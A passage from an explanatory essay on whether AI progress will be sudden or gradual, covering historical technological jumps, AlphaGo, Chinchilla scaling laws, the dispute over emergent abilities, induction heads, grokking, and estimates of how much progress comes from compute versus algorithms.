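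The Wright brothers went from gliders to powered flight within a few years, using a wind tunnel, a light engine and a good method of control. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020), a spreadsheet of possible jumps, describes them as "more analytical and capable than any before them". They also had few serious competitors, which left a lot for one small team to find. But their first aircraft wasn't much use, and airspeed records then rose fairly smoothly. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years of progress between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956.

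The big jump came in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The Wrights' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aircraft couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the liners, so the crossing record reflected 16 years of progress in aircraft speed all at once.

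This is a clear example of the missing-quantity model, and someone who had plotted the range and speed of aircraft could have predicted the jump. Missiles were similarly predictable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must reach about 7,000 knots before it starts coasting. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin.

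Guns improved much more gradually. In the fifteenth century the arquebus was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate. Muskets and rifles followed, with many smaller inventions in between. Even breech-loading rifles, which someone had suggested to AI Impacts as a likely jump, didn't raise the firing rate much above that of other guns at the time. Armies had paid for better guns for centuries, so many people were usually looking for the next improvement.

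In the money and effort it attracts, AI is now more like guns than early aircraft. But that would be little reassurance if intelligence allowed a breakthrough like fission, because the size of fission's jump in explosive power came from physics, not from earlier neglect of the field.

### Hanson on small gains

Hanson bases his case for small gains on economic studies rather than famous inventions. In these studies, productivity rises mostly through many modest improvements that people make as they produce and use things. He has also argued from academic citations, which roughly indicate how useful other researchers find a paper. In 2008 Filippo Radicchi and colleagues divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, and found that the results had nearly the same distribution in every field they examined. If big ideas account for about the same share of progress in every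 field, there is little reason to expect AI to be an exception.

On the curve Radicchi and colleagues fitted, the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of citations and the top 10% receive about 44%. A few ideas matter much more than the rest, but no single one dominates. However, citations probably understate the importance of the largest ideas, because a later author cites a paper once whether it merely helped or made the whole subject possible, and people often stop citing an idea once everyone knows it.

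The board game Arimaa provides a more direct measurement. Its inventor designed it to be difficult for computers, and in 2015 a program finally beat strong human players in an official challenge. The program had gained about 400 rating points in the year before. A couple of changes contributed about 80 points each, a few contributed 25 to 35, and many others contributed less. The two largest provided about 40% of the gain. This fits the many-small-innovations view fairly well, though some of the innovations were larger than the name suggests.

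Hanson accepts that a few changes in history were much bigger. He estimates that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry took off. Small gains can add up slowly in one era and quickly in the next, so his evidence is stronger against a jump in level than against a large change in rate.

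### Is the base rate too low?

In discussions after the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested an initial probability of about 5% that AI will make the kind of jump Yudkowsky expects. He reasoned that if about one technology in twenty has made such a jump, one should start from that rate and adjust for what is known about AI.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that big jumps are much more common. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list instead of looking for promising cases. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He then guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four, or 8%.

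A reply from the AI Impacts side compared the two lists. Eight technologies were on both, and Sempere considered seven of them plausible big jumps. AI Impacts had found large, clear jumps in three. If the same share of his 12 held up, about five would remain, or 10%, so his guess of a third was reasonable. The reply also pointed out that some of his categories are very broad. "Robotics", for example, contains many separate technologies, and one of them may well have jumped even if jumps are rare.

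Critics also questioned some individual cases. Sempere listed a possible big jump for the transistor because of the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible. But computing power per dollar improved at nearly the same rate before and after the MOSFET was invented in 1959.

Shah thought 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history. He argued that it answers a different question, though, because the dispute is about a jump around the time AI reaches human level. The difference is large. Sempere's adjusted estimate for AI was a 30% chance that the field ever has a large, clear jump and, if so, a chance of about 2% a year. Over any particular decade that comes to

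$$0.30 \times (1 - 0.98^{10}) \approx 0.055$$

or between 5% and 6%. So Sempere's own numbers, applied to a single decade, are close to the 5% he was criticising. Shah would go lower still, since people have worked hard on AI for decades and he expects the jump in dispute to be much larger than most of those on the list.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that such rates are much use. He argued that someone in 1800 who learned that a future bomb would use entirely new physics could not have estimated its power from the history of ships and buildings. Shah agreed that new physics would be a good reason to abandon the usual rate, but he saw no equivalent in AI because he didn't think the human brain was a different kind of thing from a neural network. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether AI still lacks a core of general intelligence. The record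 of past inventions can't settle that, but it can suggest how much evidence one should want before believing that such a core is missing.

A commenter on Sempere's post made a more practical objection. Progress in shipbuilding may look continuous on a graph of European ships, but it didn't look that way to the Aztecs when the ships arrived. Similarly, a smooth trend in AI won't give much warning to people outside the leading AI companies if they don't follow it.

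### AlphaGo

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's interpretation, which includes his remark about 19 of 20 insights. AlphaGo relied on many existing techniques and added only a little to them, yet in his view it broke the trend in Go. One could find precursors for every part of it, but they would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen this either, and lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

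DeepMind's 2016 article in *Nature* contains a partial test of his point. AlphaGo had three main parts: a network that suggested moves, a network that judged positions, and fast simulated games that gave a second opinion on the position. On the article's rating scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games, the best earlier program had about 1,930 points and AlphaGo on a single machine had about 2,890. DeepMind also tried it with one part missing:

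| Version | Rating | Share of the 960-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 2,890 | 100% |
| Without the network that judged positions | 2,420 | 51% |
| Without the simulated games | 2,180 | 26% |
| Without the network that suggested moves | 2,080 | 16% |

No two of the three parts gave two thirds of the gain, so Yudkowsky is right that ability needn't be proportional to the number of ideas in place. But every incomplete version was better than the best earlier program. If DeepMind had released them one at a time, the same progress would have looked like a few large steps. Outsiders normally see only the version a company publishes, so a related question, raised on Issawiki, is how good DeepMind's second-best attempt was.

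Hardware explains some of the rise. When DeepMind ran AlphaGo on many machines, with 176 graphics processors instead of 8, its rating rose another 250 points to about 3,140. Those 250 points are about a fifth of its total lead over the earlier program. Hardware's true share is probably larger, because training the networks had already taken weeks on 50 processors, far more than most earlier Go programmers could use.

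How far AlphaGo departed from the trend is also debatable. Go players measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start. By one estimate, programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, which predicts a gain of three or four stones between 2012 and AlphaGo's first match. The actual gain was four or five, and about one of those came from the extra hardware used during play. On this measure AlphaGo was perhaps a year ahead of the trend, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires. But the records for Go are less detailed than those for chess, and AlphaGo gained about 600 more rating points before it played Lee Sedol.

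DeepMind also put much more money and talent into Go than anyone had before. Another commenter on Sempere's post argued that AlphaGo was therefore a jump in investment rather than technology, and that similar jumps are unlikely in areas where spending is already high. A reply noted that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps also came from sudden spending. The distinction still matters for AI as a whole, because a company can increase its spending a hundredfold far more easily on a board game than on its largest models.

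Hanson answered that Go is a single narrow task. A program can make a large jump in one game, just as one type of ship or gun can, but he compares general intelligence to a city or a country, which has to do many different things well. AlphaGo is weak evidence against this view because its network could only play Go.

AI Impacts has suggested an experiment that would help separate the contribution of ideas from that of hardware. A researcher or student who knew only what people understood about neural networks in the 1970s or 1980s would try to match current results using modern computers. If they came close, that would mean most of the later ideas weren't essential and the early researchers mainly lacked computing power. It would be hard to find someone competent who doesn't already know the later ideas.

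## Do abilities appear suddenly as models are scaled up?

Language models allow a cleaner test than Go does, because researchers can fix the method, train a series of models that differ only in size and amount of data, and see whether ability rises steadily or jumps. If the missing-quantity model is right about compute, ability should jump somewhere in the series without any new idea.

### A formula for the error

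A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a starting loss of 10.373 for the best-known set of scaling experiments, which is the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens.

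Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, ran those experiments at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss at the end of training, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second and third terms are the extra loss from the model's limited size and its limited training, respectively. $A$ and $B$ set the scale of these terms, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

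The group then trained a larger model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in seven. The formula has no threshold, and it predicts that using ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes a hundred times the compute, would lower the loss to 1.81, a probability of about one in six.

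The published constants are uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the fit worse. Their own constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, close to the 1.94 given by the published ones. But they put $E$ at 1.82, so more parameters and data could lower the loss by about 0.16, compared with 0.25 under the published values.

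These experiments also showed that much of the field had copied a poor choice of training data size. Developers had been training most large models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20. With the published constants, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would only reach a loss of about 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

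Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Correcting a single wrong number, the ratio of data to parameters, brought a useful gain but nothing close to a new level of ability. This result fits smooth scaling better than the missing-quantity model.

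Abilities could appear suddenly even if loss falls smoothly, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 10% to nearly 100%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.3, but its average loss falls by only 0.000023, too little to notice on a graph. If a model learned thousands of abilities this abruptly, each at a different time, the average could still fall smoothly.

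### Abilities that seemed to appear from nowhere

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, which means that nobody could have predicted it just by extending the small models' scores. For most tasks, the model saw a few worked examples in its input and then had to solve a new one. Their list includes these thresholds:

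| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | $8.9 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning on maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
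| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

(LaMDA and PaLM are Google models.)

Thresholds produce an overall jump only if many of them lie close together, and these appear to. Of these 22 thresholds, 15 lie between $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ and $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, less than a fourfold range.

But ten of those 15 are the largest model in their family. Much of the clustering probably reflects which models existed, because an ability can only "appear" at a size that somebody has trained, and the sizes were far apart. The step from GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version to its 175-billion-parameter version multiplied compute by about 13. If the compute behind leading models grew fourfold a year, that step would take almost two years, and the ability could have risen steadily throughout without anyone seeing it.

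The word-meaning task in the last row of the table gives better evidence, because researchers had guessed beforehand what might solve it. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its design, since it reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google kept the one-directional design, and its 540-billion-parameter PaLM succeeded where the 62-billion-parameter version had not. This is some evidence against the few-breakthroughs model, because about ten times more compute was enough to solve a problem that experts suspected needed a different design.

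However, the amount of compute at which an ability appears depends on the method used, and a better method can change it. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, which had more parameters and used more training compute, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that the reasons were better data and design changes, such as splitting numbers into single digits, but nobody had tested each difference separately. Thresholds also fell once people knew that an ability was possible. Training a model to follow written instructions first seemed to work only at 68 billion parameters, but another group soon managed it with 11 billion.

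### The dispute about scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed by hand for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option, so neither gives credit for getting closer to the right answer.

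The effect is the same as in the 100-step task earlier. When a model goes from getting 50% of digits right to 90%, the share of five-digit answers it gets entirely right rises from 3% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits per answer only falls from 2.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only exact matches counted as correct, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump. When the researchers rescored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, the models improved smoothly with size.

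A small test can make a weak ability look like no ability. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts, for example, has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. When researchers asked many more questions, even the smallest model they tested did better than chance.

The group then produced a jump on purpose. They trained simple networks to compress and reconstruct small photographs, a task on which nobody had reported sudden abilities, and made an ability seem to appear suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure. This is good evidence that scoring can create a jump without any sudden change in the network. The 92% figure is weaker evidence because it depends partly on how often testers used those two rules.

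Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answers improved with scale even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They still considered scoring an incomplete explanation for the sudden gains, since jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose a category, not get every part of a long answer right.

Sudden jumps on multiple-choice tasks are harder to dismiss because the smooth measures also have faults. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, and found that LaMDA's jumps on several tasks disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve when the model has learned nothing about the questions. If each question has four options, and the correct one is equally often A,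 B, C or D, a model that is always certain of A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 25% gets half that, 0.75, even though it is also guessing.

The same paper plots ability against loss instead of size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes that paper's conclusion that abilities appear when loss reaches a tipping point, which remains even with continuous measures of ability. If so, abilities depend on how well a model has learned to predict text, whether through more parameters or more data. That would be a threshold in a smoothly changing quantity, as the missing-quantity model implies.

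### When only the whole answer counts

Some answers are useful only if they are entirely correct. A bank can't use a sum with one wrong digit, and a program that controls a pump has to run. For such tasks, all-or-nothing scoring matches what people want. Switching to partial credit makes the graph smoother without making any more of the programs work.

Schaeffer and colleagues define emergence by two properties, sharpness and unpredictability, and their results are evidence mainly against unpredictability. Correct answers still increase sharply, but someone who tracks errors per digit can see roughly when whole answers will start to come out right. The missing-quantity model predicts this pattern, with little warning in the results and more in the quantity behind them. However, people must know in advance which quantity to track, which is much easier for addition than for running a company.

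Partly correct output is useful in many kinds of work. A translator can correct a rough draft, and a programmer can often fix a program that has one bug. In these cases, scoring with partial credit comes closer to measuring the output's real value, and the objection that apparent jumps come from the scoring method holds. Useful tasks also differ in length and difficulty, so even if each has a sharp threshold, a model doesn't reach them all at once. Abilities could therefore still jump on particular tasks, but a single jump across the whole economy is less likely.

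### Changes inside the network

Scores measure only a model's outputs. Researchers have also looked inside models during training and found sudden changes that don't depend on a scoring rule.

The best-known example is the induction head. An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. An induction head finds the last time the current token appeared and copies whatever came after it. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. It works with a head in an earlier layer that records which token came just before each token.

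*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured how well each model used earlier text by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, loss on the later token was less than 0.15 lower. The difference rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. That window is only 1% or 2% of a large model's training, and the change was big enough to leave a visible bump in the average loss.

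Models with only one layer never made this gain, because it requires one head to build on the output of a head in an earlier layer. The researchers then gave each head one extra adjustable number, which let it mix information about a token with information about the token before. With that change, one-layer models made the gain too, and deeper models made it earlier. Removing induction heads from small trained models also eliminated most of their ability to learn from context. For large models, the researchers had only correlations, in some cases from just 15 snapshots of a training run.

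The one-layer experiment is a small-scale example of a missing gear. The model gains the ability if it is given a second layer, which anyone could have done, or if its design is changed slightly. However, every model with at least two layers made this gain early in training, and its size was about the same in small and large models. Someone who compared only finished models would have seen no jump between, say, a 10-billion-parameter model and a 100-billion-parameter one. By AI Impacts' definition, which compares successive systems, induction heads caused no discontinuity among models of this kind.

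Induction heads may still explain jumps on other tasks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also cites 2024 work by Lu and colleagues, who argue that supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning, together with memory and knowledge of language. If many tests depend on one general skill, a gain in that skill could raise many scores at once, as both jump models predict.

#### Grokking

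Researchers call delayed generalisation "grokking". Power and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of a table of division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock, and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered almost all of the training half correctly. It hardly improved on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly everything right. The data and the network's design stayed the same throughout, and only the amount of training increased.

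Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the long wait. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, then analyzed the trained network. It had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle and to add numbers by adding rotations. They could then measure how much of this method was present at each earlier stage of training.

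They found that training had three phases. The network first memorised the training answers, which took about 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the rotation method, while its error on unseen sums barely moved. It then removed what it had memorised, and the error on unseen sums fell sharply only in this last phase. The removal came from weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking parameters and so favours the more compact solution.

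Grokking supports the missing-quantity model's claim that more of a known input can produce a sudden gain after a long period with none, and also the claim that such gains have gradual causes. It is less useful for warning of such gains in practice, because Nanda and colleagues found the right thing to measure only after they had understood the finished network. The set-up was also unusual, because these small networks went over the same few thousand sums many times, whereas a large language model sees most of its text only a few times and has much less to gain by memorising it.

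### The same model trained many times

Nearly all the graphs in this dispute show one model at each size. But every training run starts from random parameters, which depend on a setting called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small transformers with hundreds of different seeds. In one task, the models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers.

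At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether a run had learned a method that worked on longer numbers. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both rose gradually. But the most common result, which is roughly what someone with a single run is likely to see, jumped from failure to success.

A single training run can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that 30% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next size up, and that a success scores 90 and a failure 0. The average score over many runs rises from 27 to 54. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing a jump from 0 to 90, and a 12% chance of seeing the score fall from 90 to 0.

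The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so scoring can't explain them. They also saw the two clusters in Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. They reset the last layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter version using 80 different seeds, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most runs scored near zero because they couldn't answer in the right format. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above chance. Above 20%, they all reached about chance level or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version already did so at 10%.

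One quantity, depth, also had a real threshold. On the addition task, single-layer models never succeeded on longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so an ordinary scaling graph would have misplaced the threshold there instead of at the size where success first became possible.

These results partly support both sides of the scoring dispute. An individual model either has the method or lacks it, but the probability of having it changes smoothly with size. This makes forecasting harder, because a company usually trains its largest model only once. If a rival with the same compute fails to match one of that model's abilities, the rival may have had bad luck rather than lacked a secret idea. Large models succeed more reliably than small ones, so luck should matter less for abilities well within their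 reach than for those they have only just become able to learn.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what distinguishes training runs that produce an ability from those that don't. It uses Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, and compares ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The ability appeared at a different point in each run, earlier on average in larger models, and usually between one saved copy and the next, a gap of 1,000 steps, or less than 1% of training.

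The researchers then tried to create the ability early. They took the last saved copy of the model that failed the task and the first that succeeded, and made 16 attention heads in the failing copy attend to the same tokens as they did in the successful one. This change alone recovered most of the missing performance. The failing copy therefore already had nearly everything the task needed except the right attention patterns.

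This is probably the best evidence for the missing-quantity model from inside a language model, because the experiment supplied only the last piece and the rest started working. It concerns narrow skills in small models, such as completing a pattern or working out which person a sentence refers to. Nobody has shown that planning or scientific research depends on a few attention patterns in the same way.

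The group also found a hint that new ideas matter. In an artificial task with a known correct pattern, a transformer learned slowly and in sudden steps, or not at all when the sequence was long. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the correct pattern, it learned smoothly and almost at once. MLP-Mixer, a 2021 architecture that combines tokens without attention, learned the pattern about ten times better than the transformer. These results come from one artificial task, but they show that what looks like a lack of scale can partly be a weakness of the architecture.

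### Can anyone see a jump coming?

If people can predict when an ability will appear by studying weaker models, that counts against the few-breakthroughs model, which implies almost no warning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to do this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, using models that still scored at chance. They found that fine-tuning small models (training them further on the task itself) made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of fine-tuning, they could fit a curve and estimate when the ability would appear without it.

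The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already shown a jump, including MMLU and a set of school maths problems. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. If compute grows fourfold a year, that gives about a year's warning. The method requires a test for the ability, so it can't predict abilities that nobody has thought to test. The results suggest that at least some jumps come from gradual improvement that didn't show up in earlier benchmark scores.

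In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked the broader question of how high a score developers can get from a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 7,000 saved models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used only earlier models to fit a smooth curve near the top of the scores at each level of compute, then checked whether later models' scores stayed below it.

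On four of the six benchmarks, the old curves remained accurate, with an error of less than 2 percentage points in the share of new models they covered. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the estimated best score was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The smooth-scaling view predicts that such curves will stay stable, as these did over four years. Performance on a single question or skill could still have jumped, because a benchmark averages over many of them and the fitted curve is smooth by design.

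Mathematical reasoning was the exception, as the best attainable score at a given amount of compute kept rising from one generation of models to the next. This comparison holds pretraining compute fixed, so developers must have found ways other than adding more of it to make their models better at mathematics.

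## How much recent progress came from ideas and how much from scale?

The most direct way to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute is to run new methods on old computers and old methods on new ones. Researchers have done this for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 test that paired solvers from 2019 with computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s with computers from 2019. Both pairings solved a similar number of problems, so about twenty years of better software had helped roughly as much as twenty years of better hardware.

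Katja Grace of AI Impacts found something similar in 2013, when she compared several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes her conclusion that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, and that the algorithmic gains came mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve.

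For language models, the full swap would mean spending as much to train an outdated design as a current one, which companies have little reason to do. Researchers therefore estimate the split from existing models.

### Adding up the two contributions

If a new method reaches last year's score with a third of the compute, a company that uses as much compute as before triples its effective compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and that better algorithms add a gain of roughly two- to sixfold a year. With fivefold growth in compute and a threefold gain from algorithms, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year.

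Because the two factors multiply, their shares have to come from logarithms. The share that belongs to compute is

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 15} = \frac{1.61}{2.71} \approx 59\%$$

The answer changes a good deal with the estimate for algorithms:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Share from compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 70% |
| 3× | 15× | 59% |
| 6× | 30× | 47% |
| 16× | 80× | 37% |
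| 60× | 300× | 28% |

Each of these rows is close to a published estimate. Compute is fairly easy to count, so nearly all the disagreement is about the first column.

### Estimating the gain from algorithms

Ho and colleagues started from the formula for loss in the Chinchilla experiments, but replaced the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$ with "effective" values that grow over time:

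$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the date of publication, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates of progress. If two models have the same size and amount of training text, but one came out three years later and predicts text better, the fit attributes the difference to algorithms.

A study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so algorithms became about 2.7 times as efficient each year. Growth in compute contributed more to progress over the period than better algorithms did. The study left out everything developers do to a model after pretraining, such as training it to reason at length.

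It also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho himself calls one criticism of this assumption, from the economist Parker Whitfill, potentially devastating. Developers with better methods may also use more compute, which makes the effects of methods and compute hard to separate in the fit. True growth might be up to nine times slower than estimated, but it could also be faster.

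More recent models need a different yardstick, because they soon reach the top of any one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{compute}) + b$$

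where $k$ is how much extra compute helps when the method stays the same, and $b$ is the quality of the method. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, $k$ averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. To get that much improvement from compute alone, developers would have needed $e^{0.297/0.168}$ times as much of it, or about six times.

However, the estimate of algorithmic progress varies across the three model families. It is fivefold a year using only the first Llama family, fourfold using only Llama 2, and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1. Extra compute appeared to help less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the calculation attributed more of the progress to algorithms. If compute grows fivefold a year, compute accounts for 54% of progress using the Llama 2 estimate and 35% using the Llama 3.1 estimate. Each family has only four models, and Ho and colleagues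 could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed.

### Catching up and moving ahead

A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each chosen score on a combined benchmark, the paper finds the model that reached it with the least compute at each date and draws a line through those models. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold per year by the median across all the scores, and 57-fold by a weighted average.

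These figures measure how little compute it takes to repeat what others have already done. Repeating is easier partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model's compute looks very low because the count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation helps people catch up, but it cannot by itself take the best models much further. Putting 60× into the table above would therefore understate what compute contributes at the frontier.

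The lines also rest on very few models. The compute needed to reach one score fell about twofold a year, while for another it fell about 30,000-fold. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the gain over a year would be $5^{12}$, or about 244 million-fold.

Shah, a co-author of the benchmark-combining study, argued in a LessWrong comment on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* that two unusually inefficient models were driving the result. The MIRI researcher reran the analysis without them and got 44-fold for the average and the same 16-fold for the median, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the figures were too high, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because reasoning models use extra compute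 when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. But he agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. He forecast progress on one particular score, which implied that the compute needed to reach it would fall about 13-fold in a year, close to MIRI's overall guess of 20-fold.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The "secret sauce" is a company's private efficiency techniques, not an undiscovered core of intelligence. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of differences in performance. The compute used to train the top model rose almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute large developers needed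 to reach a modest score fell 50-fold.

The frontier figure probably overstates compute's share. The top model in the first period was Llama 2 70B, even though the much stronger GPT-4 was already out, so compute appears to have grown faster than it did. The 7.5-fold gain took about 19 months. At its usual growth rate of fivefold a year, compute would have grown about 13-fold in that time, and its share would be about 56%.

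Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's review is that software, including data and post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The evidence is therefore consistent with compute accounting for anywhere from about 30% to 70% of progress at the frontier. It does rule out the simplest explanations, in which either compute or software produced nearly all of the progress.

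### Which ideas mattered

The four views also disagree about whether the gain from algorithms came from a few ideas or many. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind it. They had a large gain to explain, since the earlier study's rate implies that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

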